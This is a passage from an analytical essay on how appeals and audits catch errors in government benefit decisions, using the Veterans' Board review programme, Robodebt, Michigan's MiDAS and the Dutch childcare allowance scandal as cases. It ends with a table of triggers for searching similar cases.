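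A lenient standard can produce such a figure. Suppose the attorneys check 200 drafts, and a court would send back 60 of them because the judge failed to explain her reasoning properly. If the attorneys record an error only when no reasonable person could defend the draft, they may record 12. The Board would then report 94 per cent accuracy although 30 per cent of the drafts were defective. The leniency also makes the review less useful, because the judge never hears about the other 48 defective drafts.

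Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme's failure was probably built into its design, because correcting more errors would have lowered the accuracy figure used to judge the Board. David Ames, a co-author who had run the quality-review office, said the Board had wasted talented attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number".

The three-quarters figure needs the same caution as any other result from appeals, because it covers only decisions that veterans chose to appeal, and a remand doesn't mean the veteran was entitled to the money. The random comparison is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that this particular programme failed, and a stricter one might have worked. Ho, Marcus and Ray also note from the study that errors were about as common in cases that nobody appealed as in the Board's cases overall, so the Board couldn't assume that veterans who didn't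 appeal had received correct decisions.

### When one fault affects everyone

The department that ran Robodebt in Australia kept averaging people's incomes despite hundreds of tribunal decisions against it. The courts could have ended the practice, but someone had to bring a case and see it through. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department withdrew the debt before a judge could rule. Another claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case even after her debt was also dropped, partly because the government had taken her tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging could not establish what she owed, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. The following May it announced that it would refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. It had records of who had paid, so most people didn't need to apply for a refund. Claimants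 also brought a class action, which the government settled for another A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

In Michigan, relatively few of the people affected reached an appeal. From October 2013 the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. According to the allegations a federal appeals court recounted in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did, and treated a mismatch with her weekly reports as a sign of fraud. It then sent her a questionnaire, and if she didn't answer within ten days, it automatically found her guilty of fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefits she had received.

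Many of these people no longer claimed benefits and never looked at the online accounts where the agency left its messages. Some first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refunds, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. Lawyers who got cases before an administrative judge reported winning most of them, but each win cleared only one person. The agency's reversal rate would have reflected only the few people who appealed, leaving out the thousands whose notices went unread.

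The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, amid press attention and a federal lawsuit. When it rechecked 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in 93 per cent. The state refunded about $21 million and later changed the law so that an employee must examine the facts before the agency finds fraud. But the refunds didn't compensate people for going bankrupt or losing their homes. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

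The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the cost, the office demanded the entire allowance back, which could mean repaying tens of thousands of euros over a shortfall of a few hundred. Parents could appeal to the courts, which examined this rule and upheld it. The office also used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor.

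For years, judges saw in parents' appeals how harsh the all-or-nothing rule was. But until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the tax office's view that the law required the rule, and lower courts mostly followed. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the administrative courts had helped to keep the practice going. The appeals could reveal even less about the model, because parents didn't know why the office had picked them.

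In 2017 the National Ombudsman became the first official to show the pattern, by examining the treatment of 232 families together instead of one at a time. By the time the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, it had promised each wronged parent at least 30,000 euros. But parents had to apply, and officials have taken years to assess individual losses. Tens of thousands of families have come forward. A flat payment was a good way to get money to people quickly, but requiring an application repeats a weakness of appeals, because the people least able to deal with the tax office had to approach it again.

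Software played a smaller part in the Dutch scandal than in the other two. The model affected which parents the office checked, but the ruinous repayments came from how officials interpreted the law. An audit of the model alone could have removed its bias but left the repayment rule in place.

### Individual rights or system audits

Some scholars conclude that the law puts too much weight on the individual's right to object. Writing about American civil courts, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that due process should also cover how institutions organise themselves to decide large numbers of cases accurately. Many people in those courts have no lawyer, so a procedure that helps only those able to use it will leave many errors in place. Ho, Marcus and Ray apply similar reasoning to agencies. They report that by the early 2000s the Social Security Administration had found that courts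 kept sending claims back for similar reasons, and that these rulings had done little to change how its judges behaved.

Automation strengthens this argument. The legal scholar Danielle Citron observed in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems combine decisions about individuals with rule-making. An agency normally has to consult the public before it makes a rule, but a programmer who decides how to treat back payments can change the result for thousands of people without consulting anyone. A claimant who appeals her refusal can't easily challenge a rule she doesn't know exists.

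But audits have weaknesses that appeals don't. The Veterans' Board controlled the checks on its own work and made them lenient. An agency can also commission an audit, receive a bad result and do nothing, as Robodebt's officials did with legal advice. A claimant with a right to appeal can force the agency to answer her, and if she can reach a court, she may obtain a binding order. The agency can't refuse her a remedy just because its overall figures look good.

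Agencies that make serious decisions need both audits and appeals, and can use each to check the other. If auditors report that 99 per cent of refusals are right but reviewers confirm mistakes in 3 per cent of them, the agency should find out what the auditors missed. Better measurement wouldn't have stopped Robodebt, though, unless a rule had also required officials to act on what they already knew.

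### When to search for similar cases

An agency should decide in advance which appeal results require it to look beyond the individual case. To apply these rules, it needs to record why each decision was reversed.

| What the agency finds | What it should do next |
|---|---|
| One reversal caused by code that misapplies a rule | Fix the code and search every file it could have affected |
| One reversal caused by wrong data from a supplier | Recheck everyone in the same batch of data |
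| A tribunal rejects the agency's legal position | Seek a binding ruling promptly, or stop using the method |
| One issue or group has an unusually high reversal rate | Check a random sample of its unappealed refusals |
| Confirmed mistakes exceed the stated error limit | Pause similar refusals until it finds the cause |
| Many refusals in a group, but almost no appeals | Check that notices are arriving, and sample the files |

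One case is enough evidence to repair a coding fault because the software will repeat the fault whenever the same facts arise. An unusual reversal rate is weaker evidence that the system needs repair. Suppose reviewers reverse 28 of 40 refusals (70 per cent) for seasonal workers, but only 40 per cent for other claimants. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large if the agency had chosen to examine seasonal workers before seeing the results. But an agency that compares dozens of groups will find a few unusual rates by chance, so it should check more files before concluding that the model is at fault.

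To fix the fault in back payments, the agency should first correct the rule and stop collecting debts that depend on the faulty version. It should then search the 9,600 refusals that still stand, including 600 that reviewers upheld on appeal. Suppose 1,100 of these files contain a one-off payment, and the agency recalculates each claim and finds that it should have paid 470 people. Of these, 450 had never appealed and 20 had appealed to reviewers who missed the fault.

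The agency should pay those 470 people without asking them to apply, and explain the mistake in a letter that also tells them how to claim for further losses, such as bank charges or an eviction. Where the file doesn't show whether a payment was a one-off, an officer should contact the claimant. The agency should also check a random sample of the 8,500 files the search left out, in case some back payments appear under another name. If it checks 200 files and finds no back payments, the search probably missed fewer than about 130 such files.

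Someone outside the team that runs the model should decide whether a trigger has been met. That person needs the power to suspend the affected refusals and should publish each decision, including any decision not to search. Otherwise, officials who want to keep the system running can treat even the 300th reversal as an isolated mistake.
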